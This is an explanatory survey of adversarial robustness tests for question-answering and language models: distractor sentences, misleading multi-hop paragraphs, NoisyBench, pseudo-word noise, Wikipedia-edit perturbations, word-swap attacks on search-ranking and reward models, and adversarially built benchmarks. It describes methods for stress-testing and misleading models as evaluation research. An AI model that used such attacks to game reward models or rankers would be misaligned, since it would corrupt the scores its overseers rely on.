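Small score differences between the newer models mean little, because scores also vary between research groups. For example, the BERT that Yang and colleagues trained scored higher than BERT-Base on ordinary questions but slightly lower under the AddSent attack.

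In 2021, Bowman knew of no scores for newer models on these sets. In the 2026 study described above, ELECTRA-base still answered about 17 percentage points fewer questions exactly right under AddSent before it was trained on attack examples. Large language models are harder to test this way because Jia and Liang's 2017 sentences and the SQuAD answers have been online for years, and a model may have been trained on both. None of the tests of large language models below uses those sentences.

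### Distractors that form a false chain of reasoning

In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024) applied a similar idea to HotpotQA, a dataset in which each question comes with ten paragraphs, two of which must be combined to find the answer. One question asks who created the 2003 remake of a 1983 vehicular combat game developed by Bally Midway. One paragraph identifies the game as *Spy Hunter*, and another names Adam Dawes as the creator of the remake. GPT-4 first answered correctly. After the researchers added a paragraph about *Road Blaster*, a 1983 combat game by Atari, and another saying that Jonathan Fields remade it in 2003, GPT-4 changed its answer to "Jonathan Fields".

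These paragraphs are compatible with the correct answer because Atari is not Bally Midway. As in the Tadakatsu sentence, a changed name makes the difference, but here the model has to follow two steps to reach the wrong answer. Bhuiya and colleagues produced the fake paragraphs as follows:

1. Take the two simpler questions that make up the original one.
2. Change a detail in them. GPT-4 supplies new names, and the language model RoBERTa suggests replacements for other words, such as "playoff games" for "home games".
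3. Have GPT-4 invent an answer to the first altered question, insert it into the second, and invent an answer to that one too.
4. Have GPT-4 write a paragraph around each invented answer.
5. Replace two or four of the eight unneeded paragraphs with fake ones, so that the model has about as much to read as before.

GPT-3.5's F1 score fell from 77.2 to 52.7. GPT-4's score fell less, from 87.1 to 79.9 with two fake paragraphs and from 91.1 to 77.0 with four. Cost limited the GPT-4 test to 250 examples across both settings. GPT-4's scores without an attack differed by 4 points between the two settings, so chance may explain part of the difference between its 7-point and 14-point losses.

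Word overlap alone did not seem enough to mislead later models. AddDoc, an older attack that adds paragraphs sharing many words with the question, had misled earlier models trained on HotpotQA. Bhuiya and colleagues ran it on three open models, Llama-2-13B, Llama-2-70B and Mixtral-8x7B, and none of the models' scores fell. They didn't run it on GPT-4.

They also compared large language models with Longformer, a smaller model that they trained on HotpotQA. Longformer's performance fell more when all the fake paragraphs came from the second of the two simpler questions, which asks for the final answer, while the large language models' performance fell less. This suggests that Longformer relied more on matching words. However, GPT-3.5 did about as badly when the fake paragraphs didn't form a connected chain, so a false chain isn't always needed to mislead a model.

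The evidence that people can cope with these paragraphs is weaker than for AddOneSent. Bhuiya and colleagues checked 100 examples with changed names and found no contradictions, and they discarded 13 of the 132 examples with other changes. Five people then answered 49 multiple-choice questions using only the relevant sentences. They got 70.6 percent right on average, and pooling their votes raised this to 84.6 percent. Nobody answered the same questions without the fake text, so it's unclear how many of the mistakes it caused.

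### Misleading text in NoisyBench

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested seven models on NoisyBench, which puts long distracting texts before questions from eleven datasets. The tasks include finding answers in search results, solving science and maths problems, and handling customer requests with software tools. These are the averages for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025:

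| Text added | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 77.8 |
| Random documents | 70.8 |
| Unrelated chat history | 62.5 |
| Misleading text resembling the question | 48.0 |

The average is a harmonic mean, the same kind of mean that F1 uses. If $x_1,\dots,x_{11}$ are the scores on the eleven datasets, it is

$$\frac{11}{\sum_{i=1}^{11} 1/x_i}$$

This gives low scores extra weight. With an ordinary mean, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score falls from 80.2 to 57.0 under misleading text, a loss of 23 points instead of 30. The choice of mean has a larger effect on the paper's headline figure, a drop of "up to 80%". That figure comes from a small model with 8 billion parameters, which scored only 0.8 on one customer-service dataset. Its ordinary mean fell by 45%.

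Gemini 2.5 Pro's losses also varied by dataset. It lost between 33 and 51 points on each of five datasets, but only 4.5 on competition maths and 1.6 on one of the three search datasets.

To meet Jia and Liang's condition, Lee and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote their distractors, that the correct answer must stay the same. One of their printed examples clearly meets the condition. The question is which of two people, a bartender or a psychologist, was not involved in a theft, and the added story describes a device vanishing from a shop but does not name who took it.

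Lee and colleagues' checks were too weak to establish this for the whole benchmark. A language model judged each distractor, and this removed 2.7 percent of the examples. But the printed instructions describe a distractor as an "incorrect option", as in a multiple-choice test, and require it to be a date if the correct answer is a date. That makes little sense for a passage thousands of words long. They don't report a human check. For the three search datasets, they used misleading documents that came with the original benchmarks instead of writing new distractors.

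In at least one example, the added text seems incompatible with the correct answer. The question mentions two parents, Noor and Miguel, and asks which of them strictly obeys their husband. The correct answer is "Not enough info", but the model answered "Noor". Judging by the model's reasoning, the added text told a story in which Noor listened to her husband Omar and accepted his view. One episode doesn't prove strict obedience, but it is some evidence for "Noor", and some human readers would probably choose that answer too.

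This example comes from BBQ, a social bias test on which Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 94.0 to 60.5. Lee and colleagues attribute that drop to random distractors, but their table lists 60.5 under misleading text. Random documents lowered the score only to 90.0, and unrelated chats lowered it to 84.0. Some of the bias that the misleading text seemed to cause may therefore be a reasonable response to new information.

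Some individual scores are also doubtful. One table gives 28.0 and another 61.0 for what appears to be the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same search dataset with misleading text. NoisyBench is good evidence that long distracting texts hurt these models, but the 30-point fall does not reliably measure how often they misread compatible text.

### Meaningless text and answers that flip

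Zhang, Koyejo and Yang got very different results in *The Illusion of Robustness* (July 2026), which tested text that could hardly mislead anyone. They put about 21,000 characters of pseudo-words, made from random letters, before each question in four datasets, which ranged from multiple-choice science to short factual questions. GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by no more than 0.9 points on any dataset.

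An unchanged average can hide many changed answers, so the researchers asked each question 20 times without the pseudo-words and 20 times with them. Let $\Delta_i$ be the change in the share of correct answers to question $i$. Their first measure, instability, is the average size of this change, whether up or down, over all $N$ questions:

$$\mathrm{INS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\Delta_i|$$

The second, worst-tail degradation, is the average loss among the tenth of the questions that lost most. If $m$ is the number of those questions and $\Delta_{(1)}$ is the most negative change, then

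$$\mathrm{WTD}=-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{\ell=1}^{m}\Delta_{(\ell)}$$

Suppose a test has ten questions. Accuracy falls from 90 to 40 percent on one, rises from 30 to 80 percent on another, and doesn't change on the other eight. Average accuracy stays the same, but instability is 10 points and worst-tail degradation is 50.

Both measures would be above zero even if the pseudo-words had no effect. If a model gets a question right half the time, its accuracy in two sets of 20 attempts will differ by about 13 percentage points on average. Zhang and colleagues estimated this chance variation by comparing random samples of the runs without pseudo-words, and subtracted it.

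GPT-5.5's instability was then between 1.4 and 4.9 points, and its worst-tail degradation was between 4.3 and 12.2 points. Mistral Large 3 did much worse. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, its average score fell by only 3.0 points, but its score on the worst-affected tenth of the questions fell by 53.2.

Pseudo-words affected different questions in different models. On one dataset, the average correlation between models in how much each question was affected was 0.00. An AddSent sentence that fooled one model tended to fool others, but pseudo-words don't offer a wrong answer that several models might choose. They seem to disturb answers that a model was already unsure of, since questions with less consistent answers were affected somewhat more.

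GPT-5.5 and most of the other models answered without a separate reasoning stage. When Zhang and colleagues asked the older GPT-4.1 to work step by step, its worst-tail degradation on one dataset fell from 19.7 to 6.4. But reasoning doesn't always help with misleading text. When Lee and colleagues generated five answers to each NoisyBench question, the longer answers were correct less often. Confusion may have caused the extra length, rather than the reverse.

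### Whether resemblance explains the difference

One simple explanation for the gap between 30 points and 0.9 is that misleading text resembles the question, while pseudo-words don't. NoisyBench offers some support for this, since Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 7 points with random documents and 30 with misleading text on the same questions. Lee and colleagues also grouped the added texts by their similarity to the question and found that accuracy fell as similarity rose. But they grouped random and misleading texts together, so the most similar group is probably mostly misleading texts, which differ from the others in more than similarity.

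One model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, answered GPQA questions in both studies, which allows a closer comparison:

| Text added | Source | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-words | Zhang and colleagues | 63.4 | 61.3 |
| Random documents | Lee and colleagues | 78.2 | 75.3 |
| Misleading text | Lee and colleagues | 78.2 | 73.2 |
| Unrelated chat history | Lee and colleagues | 78.2 | 65.9 |

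The starting scores differ partly because Zhang and colleagues used the lowest reasoning setting and Lee and colleagues the highest. Still, misleading text lowered the model's score by only about 3 points more than pseudo-words did, and unrelated chats lowered it the most. Resemblance in content can't explain this pattern. The form of the text may matter more, since a chat history contains other requests that a model might try to answer. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that GPT-5.4's answers were least stable after a series of unrelated questions and answers.

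Resemblance probably matters more when the model must find the answer in the text it receives, as in SQuAD. On the search dataset MultihopRAG, random documents lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 84.0 to 81.0, and misleading ones lowered it to 33.0. But the effect depends heavily on the model, since gpt-oss-120b's score fell only from 77.0 to 72.4 with the misleading documents.

A similar sentence can even help. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, studied five small open models that completed sentences such as "The capital of Germany is". They measured the change in the logit of "Berlin", which is the raw score that a model gives a word before turning scores into probabilities:

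| Sentence added before the question | Change in the score for "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
| "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |

The sentence about France is close to what AddSent would generate, with one country and one city changed, but it raised the score for the right answer. That sentence shows the model what kind of answer to give. The sentence about Munich contradicts the correct answer, so it wouldn't be a valid distractor.

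This is a single example, and the table doesn't show whether the score for "Paris" rose even more. The models also had to recall the answer instead of finding it in a paragraph. But the sentence about computers contains no other possible answer and still lowers the score for "Berlin". Kukreja and colleagues traced part of this effect to about ten attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from one word to another. Blocking these heads' access to the unrelated text restored 57 percent of the accuracy lost on four other tasks.

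Resemblance therefore explains at most part of the difference. The two main studies also differ in their models, tasks and scoring, and some of NoisyBench's misleading texts may change the correct answer. A fairer test would give the same models both distractors that don't change the correct answer and unrelated text of the same length, and have people answer the questions too.

### Rewording taken from Wikipedia edits

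Wikipedia's editors constantly revise the articles that SQuAD's paragraphs come from. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2025) tests models on these edits, which were not written to attack models. It replaces SQuAD paragraphs with edited versions from Wikipedia and keeps only the questions whose answers still appear in the text. The edits include corrected grammar, added detail and vandalism.

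The researchers tested sixteen versions of BERT and related models on ordinary edits, and none lost more than about 1.5 percent of its overall F1 score. They then searched for the edits that had caused these models to fail, and gave the resulting questions to larger models. GPT-4o's score fell from 93.2 to 85.9 on 234 such questions from the original SQuAD.

For large language models, Wu and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it contained the right words anywhere, because these models often reply in full sentences. Under this lenient rule, a model that replied "either Prague or Chicago" to the Tesla question would be marked correct, so the scores may miss some confusion.

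The edited paragraphs also don't always support the old answer. People checked 210 edits that had fooled at least one of the older models and judged 86 percent valid. If the 234 questions contained the same share of invalid edits, even a perfect reader could lose up to 14 points, about twice as much as GPT-4o did. But *Beyond Static Synthetic Noise* (Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2026), the later version of the study, reports that human performance stayed stable on the selected questions, which makes it more likely that many of the models' errors were real.

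The 2026 version also mentions drops of up to 28.28 percent among "state-of-the-art" language models. In the 2025 results, that figure is for Falcon-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2023 whose score fell from 32.8 to 23.5. The loss of about 9 points looks larger as a percentage because the starting score was so low.

Thirteen open models lost an average of 22 percent of their scores on DROP, a dataset that requires counting and arithmetic, compared with 5 percent on HotpotQA. An edit that changes one number can change the result of a calculation even if the old answer still appears in the paragraph. The 2025 validity check covered only SQuAD, so some answers counted as errors on DROP may be correct for the edited text.

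Wu and colleagues report that showing a language model some edited examples in its prompt made it more robust, though they don't consider the problem solved.

### Word swaps against language models

In word-swap tests of large language models, many of the supposed synonyms change the meaning, as they did with TextFooler. In *From Insight to Exploit*, a language model wrote the edits used to test GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, so the results don't directly measure how these models handle single-word substitutions.

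Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, chose tasks in which the edits don't have to preserve the meaning. They attacked search-ranking models and reward models, which rate a language model's replies during training. In one attack, a program swaps words in an irrelevant passage until the ranking model puts it first, trying 256 versions at each step for up to 512 steps. Tamber and colleagues found that smaller searches could make a model look more robust than it was.

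This removes the need for synonyms, but the altered passages still need a validity check, because hundreds of swaps might make an irrelevant passage relevant, and the model would then be right to rank it higher. A second attack, which has less of this problem, inserts an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage or a good reply and counts any rise in the score as a failure. Training against one kind of attack often gave little protection against others, while combining methods gave stronger protection and also improved the models' ordinary performance.

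Zhang and colleagues tested the newest models in these studies, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.20, but only with pseudo-words, the least misleading type of text. The strongest models tested with misleading passages were GPT-4 in the 2024 study and Gemini 2.5 Pro in NoisyBench. GPT-4o was the strongest OpenAI model in the 2025 test of Wikipedia edits. None of these four studies included GPT-6, Gemini 4 or any Claude model.

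## What the attacks show about benchmark accuracy

Most of the models that these attacks misled had scored well on ordinary questions. A test set can miss a weakness like this because it resembles the training set. SQuAD's test questions come from the same pool of Wikipedia articles as its training questions, and the same kind of crowdworkers wrote them, so a habit that helps in training also helps in the test. The argument from an attack to a conclusion about the benchmark runs as follows:

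1. A cue that usually works on the training set usually works on the test set too, so a model that relies on it scores well.
2. On SQuAD, looking for words from the question and for the right type of answer usually works.
3. A distractor sentence makes this cue point to a wrong answer but leaves the correct answer unchanged.
4. If the model's answer follows the cue, the model was relying on it, and its original score partly measured how often the cue works.

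### How well keyword matching works

*Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler* (Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe, 2017) gives the example "When did building activity occur on St. Kazimierz Church?" One sentence in the paragraph says that building activity occurred in many palaces and churches, and the next lists three examples, ending with "St. Kazimierz Church (1688-1692)". A program can answer just by finding a date next to the name of the church, without connecting the two sentences as a person would.

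FastQA is a network designed around this heuristic. It receives two numbers for each word of the paragraph. One marks whether the word appears in the question, and the other is a softer measure that also counts similar words. These numbers replace the detailed comparison of paragraph and question central to networks such as BiDAF. Without them, the basic network had an F1 score of 58.2 on the development set. The simple mark raised this to 71.8, and both numbers together to 74.9. The finished FastQA scored 77.1 on the test set, almost the same as a single BiDAF model (77.3).

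Weissenborn and colleagues then checked some of FastQA's answers by hand and found that the heuristic accounted for 44 of 50 correct answers and about 35 of 55 errors. The errors are better evidence that FastQA relied on the heuristic, because a careful reader would also give the correct answers but would have no reason to make a keyword matcher's mistakes. Weissenborn and colleagues believed, based on similar scores, that other models had mostly learned the same heuristic, and AddSent tested this directly on those models.

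An invented set of 100 questions shows why the ordinary score can't settle the matter. Suppose that the keyword cue gives the right answer to 80 of them. A keyword matcher gets exactly those 80 right. A careful reader ignores the cue but misreads one question in five, and so also gets 80. We then add a distractor sentence to every paragraph. In 60 of the matcher's 80 successes, the new sentence matches the question better than the true one does, while the reader falls for only two of the new sentences:

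| | Right where the cue works (of 80) | Right where it fails (of 20) | Total | Total with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matcher | 80 | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| Careful reader | 64 | 16 | 80 | 78 |

The two models already perform differently on the 20 questions where the cue fails, but the difference is hard to see in their average accuracy. A researcher who knew about the cue could score those questions separately. Adding a distractor sentence makes the cue fail on many of the other questions too.

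### What the lower scores establish

The safest conclusion is that a model's average accuracy is a poor guide to its worst-case accuracy, which counts its lowest score on any valid version of each example, including the original. Worst-case accuracy can't be higher than ordinary accuracy, but it can be zero however high ordinary accuracy is. Any attack that produces valid examples puts an upper limit on it, so the sixteen models of 2017 had an average worst-case accuracy of at most about 36. People also scored lower under AddSent, so their worst-case accuracy is below their average too. Worst-case accuracy matters most to those who expect deliberate attacks, such as the owner of a spam filter.

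The evidence that the 2017 models relied on surface overlap is strong. Nearly all of their new wrong answers came from the added sentence, and they did better when the question repeated a phrase from the original paragraph. But this doesn't show that they were incapable of anything else. Keyword matching seldom led to wrong answers on SQuAD, so training did little to teach the models to check names and dates. The evidence for reliance on overlap is also weaker for recent language models, where resemblance to the question explains only part of the harm from added text.

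Concluding that the models don't understand language is a much bigger step. Jia and Liang thought true understanding unlikely, and their results fit that view, but AddSent tests only one skill. The conclusion also depends on what "understand" means. Bowman discusses an argument by Bender and Koller that a model trained only on text can't learn meaning, because meaning connects language to something outside it. Bowman accepts this for some definitions of meaning, but points out that we can't use it to predict how well a model will do on tasks that involve only language. Under those definitions, even a perfect score under AddSent would not show understanding. If understanding instead means doing such tasks well, it comes in degrees, and one kind of failure can't show that a model has none.

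### Rankings under attack

Researchers use benchmarks to compare models as well as grade them. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue that if one system clearly beats another on a valid benchmark, this should be strong evidence that it is better at the task. It should then also do better on any other reasonable test of the same task on the same kind of text.

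SQuAD often failed this test in 2017. BiDAF Ensemble ranked third of sixteen models on the original paragraphs but twelfth under AddSent, while the single-model Mnemonic Reader rose from seventh to first. Some of these changes could be chance, because many scores were close. BiDAF Ensemble originally led Mnemonic Reader by 1.5 points on 1,000 questions, and Bowman and Dahl estimate that detecting a one-point improvement at this level takes a few thousand questions. But Mnemonic Reader led by 12.4 points under AddSent, which is too large a gap to be chance, and by 9.1 under AddOneSent, which gives every model the same sentences. The comparison may be slightly unfair to BiDAF, since Jia and Liang used it while developing the attack.

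A small lead on SQuAD was therefore poor evidence that a model could handle near misses. Large differences were better evidence, since the logistic regression came last on all three tests and the pre-trained models that later raised the SQuAD record also did much better under attack.

### Whether it matters that the sentences are unnatural

Attack sentences, such as one giving Jeff Dean's jersey number at the end of a paragraph about the Super Bowl, hardly ever appear in real encyclopedia text. A model that fails on them might still do well on real text, and the small effect of ordinary Wikipedia edits on BERT and similar models supports this. Accuracy under attack is therefore a poor estimate of how often a model will err in normal use. It is more useful for finding out what the model relies on, because an artificial sentence can separate two cues that nearly always occur together in real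 text.

Unaltered paragraphs also contain distractors. FastQA incorrectly answered a question about the date of the record low temperature in Fresno. The paragraph gives the date of the record high, July 8, 1905, just before the date of the record low, January 6, 1913. This poses the same problem as an AddSent sentence, with "high" in place of "low".

### Questions written against a live model

AddSent's rules make only a few kinds of edit, so other researchers had people write the difficult examples. SQuAD 2.0's writers worked without a model. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) had crowdworkers write a question about a passage and highlight the answer, and a model then answered the same question. If the F1 score between the two answers was above 40 percent, the model's answer counted as correct and the worker tried again. The researchers kept only the questions that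 the model got wrong by this measure.

*Beat the AI* asked workers to write questions that BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa would answer wrongly, and collected 12,000 questions against each model. Workers beat BiDAF 59.4 percent of the time and RoBERTa 44.0 percent. The longest phrase a question shared with its passage averaged three words in SQuAD but two in the questions that beat RoBERTa, so the workers had moved away from wording that makes keyword matching easy. The questions also became harder for people, whose F1 score fell from 78.5 on the BiDAF set to 73.7 on the RoBERTa set. These scores exclude questions that none of three other people could answer.

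*Adversarial NLI* (2019) describes a similar method for textual entailment, in which writers looked for examples that the model would misclassify but another person would classify correctly.

Bowman calls absolute scores on test sets made of examples that a model gets wrong "meaningless as measures of model capabilities". If a model makes any mistakes at all, one can collect them into a test set on which it scores zero. The same is true of a careful person, who will sometimes disagree with the majority about an ambiguous example.

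*Beat the AI* shows how much a model's score can fall when the test questions are chosen because that model failed them. BERT got none of the questions in its own development set exactly right, because only questions it had failed were kept. When BERT was retrained on the same data, with only the random starting values and the order of the examples changed, the new copies got 19.7 percent exactly right on average. They were no better at reading than the original, so the whole difference came from choosing questions that the original had failed.

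This objection applies only partly to AddSent. Jia and Liang chose their 1,000 questions at random and kept even those the models answered correctly. AddSent does choose the wording that hurts each model most, but AddOneSent doesn't, and it still caused most of the same loss in accuracy. A weaker form of the objection applies to both attacks. Jia and Liang designed the rules to mislead models of this kind, so the scores measure how well models resist one kind of misleading sentence rather than how well they read in general.

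Test sets made from one model's failures can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose two models each get 90 of 100 questions right but miss different questions. On a test made from the first model's ten failures, the first model scores 0% and the second scores 100%. Bowman and Dahl warn that this rewards researchers for building models that are different without being better. They add that such a test leaves out skills the model used to build it already has, even if other models lack them.

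Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used 18 models in turn to filter the easy examples out of four existing test sets. On one entailment set, most models scored between 80 and 90 percent before filtering, but none scored above 45 percent after filtering with one of the strongest models (guessing would get about 33 percent). The ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter, and a model usually lost more accuracy when the filter used the same pre-trained network. The filters also kept a disproportionate number of examples on which human annotators had disagreed, so the low scores are partly due to doubtful labels.

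### Old failures and newer models

Bowman also objects to how researchers cite the 2017 results. Linzen (2020), for example, cited Jia and Liang to support the claim that "current deep learning systems" behave unpredictably, and unlike people, when the test data differ from their training data. But the 2017 models had no BERT-style pre-training, and by 2019 the error rates under attack had fallen by about half.

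Such delays were common. Bowman took a random sample of ten papers on pre-trained models from the analysis track of a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after summer 2019, and five covered only BERT. The choice of model can change the conclusion. On one test of common sense, BERT scored slightly below chance, while the newer DeBERTa scored 96 percent. Bowman thinks understating what models can do is harmful. A company that sees its system working well may stop listening to researchers who call it incapable, even when they warn of real harm. People who underrate current systems will also prepare badly for stronger ones.

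Linzen could reasonably defend the 2020 claim by saying that it was about a kind of behaviour rather than a particular score, and that even XLNet-Base lost far more points than people did under AddOneSent. That defence doesn't justify the citation, because a 2017 paper can't show how a 2019 model behaves. Newer results don't settle the general claim, because added text can change a recent model's individual answers while leaving its average score almost unchanged.

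Bowman proposes that researchers who report a failure state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best current one, and whether someone designed the test to trick that model or a similar one.

### CheckList

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, borrowed a method from software engineers, who test what a program does without looking at its code. With their method, CheckList, a tester lists the abilities that a task needs, such as handling negation or names, and writes up to three types of test for each. These are examples of each type, with the failure rates of Google's commercial sentiment classifier in 2019:

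| Type of test | Example | Correct behaviour | Failures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | "I didn't love the food." | Classify it as negative | 76.4 |
| Invariance | Change "Cuba" to "Canada" in a tweet | Give the same answer | 20.8 |
| Directional expectation | Add "You are lame." to a tweet | Don't rate it more positive | 34.6 |

Testers can write templates instead of single sentences. For example, a program can fill each slot in "I [negation] [positive verb] the [thing]" from a list and produce every combination. These tests can expose a model that handles "didn't" but not "can't say I".

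Invariance tests check for oversensitivity, while some directional tests check for overstability. One such directional test takes two questions with the same meaning and changes a name in only one of them, for example from "Donald Trump" to "John Green". This change closely resembles AddSent's first step. BERT still classified the questions as duplicates 35.1 percent of the time.

CheckList can reveal problems that even a carefully chosen part of a benchmark misses. BERT correctly classified 91.5 percent of the film-review examples containing a negation, but failed on 84.8 percent of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." Film reviews usually contain other clues to the reviewer's opinion, so a model can often classify them correctly without processing the negation.

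These failure rates can't be combined into an overall score, because testers choose what to test and Ribeiro and colleagues reported mainly the tests with high failure rates. They are more useful for finding faults. In a two-hour study with 18 participants, those who used CheckList's list of abilities and its templates found an average of 6.2 significant faults in a model, compared with 2.2 for those who had neither.

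### Contrast sets

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed that dataset builders should also edit some of their test examples by hand. The edits are small but usually change the correct answer. The original and its edited versions form a contrast set, and a model is consistent on the set only if it gets every version right. The builders don't consult a model while editing, which avoids Bowman's objection to choosing examples that a model fails.

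One of their ten datasets tests parsers, programs that work out which words in a sentence belong together. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning "with" belongs to "talks", but in the edited version, "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". The parser they tested scores 95.7 percent on a standard benchmark. On these harder cases, it got 64.7 percent of the original attachments and 46.0 percent of the edited ones right, and it got both right in only 17.3 percent of the pairs.

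If the parser's mistakes on the two versions were independent, it would get both right about 30 percent of the time (0.647 × 0.460). The much lower figure suggests that it tended to give the same answer to both versions, whatever followed "with". Separate averages for the original and edited sentences would not have revealed this overstability. BERT showed no such pattern on film reviews, where it got 93.8 percent of the originals and 84.2 percent of the edited versions right. Its consistency was 77.8 percent, close to the 79 percent expected if its mistakes were independent.

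Gardner and colleagues also tested themselves on four of the datasets, using examples that others had edited. They scored 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the edited versions than on the originals, while the models scored 4.6 to 15.2 points lower on the same datasets. Gardner and colleagues point out that contrast sets can only show that a model lacks an ability. A model that passes may still fail on edits the set doesn't include.

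### Benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

NoisyBench is similar to AddSent because it adds distracting text to existing questions. Other recent benchmarks test new questions on existing models to make sure they are hard. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected difficult academic questions from experts and accepted a question with an exact answer only if all the leading models tested got it wrong. Those models therefore scored low partly because of how the questions were selected, as expected from Bowman's argument. Later models' scores are easier to interpret because their errors were not used to select the questions.

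Selecting questions this way also picks up questions with wrong answers in the answer key. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the research organization FutureHouse found that about 29 percent of the biology and chemistry questions had incorrect or misleading answers. The benchmark's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully. The benchmark's team later put the rate at 18 percent for a health-related subset.

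A small error rate among the submissions can grow to this size. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with a wrong answer in the key, and the models correctly answer 90 percent of the other 950. The filter removes 855 sound questions and keeps 95. It also keeps all 50 flawed ones, because a model that answers them correctly doesn't match the key. Flawed questions then make up 34 percent of the benchmark, up from 5 percent of the submissions.

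*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a manual review of 144 physics questions from the exam, which kept only 79 for a study of how models reason. Some of the others tested only recall, and some had several defensible answers. For example, one question about metal fatigue requires assuming a maximum number of loading cycles. The answer key uses 10 million, but 1 million is equally standard, so a model that uses 1 million is marked wrong even if its reasoning is sound.

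Other projects combine the live model with further checks. For *QuArch* (2025), a benchmark on computer architecture, writers can try a draft question on four language models and earn more points the more models answer it wrongly. Administrators check each question for missing assumptions and a weak rationale before approving it. *EuroExec* (2026), which tests business judgment, also runs draft questions through a current model, but uses the results to label the final questions easy, medium or hard. Its test set therefore includes questions the model did fairly well on, so it is less likely to leave out skills that current models already have.
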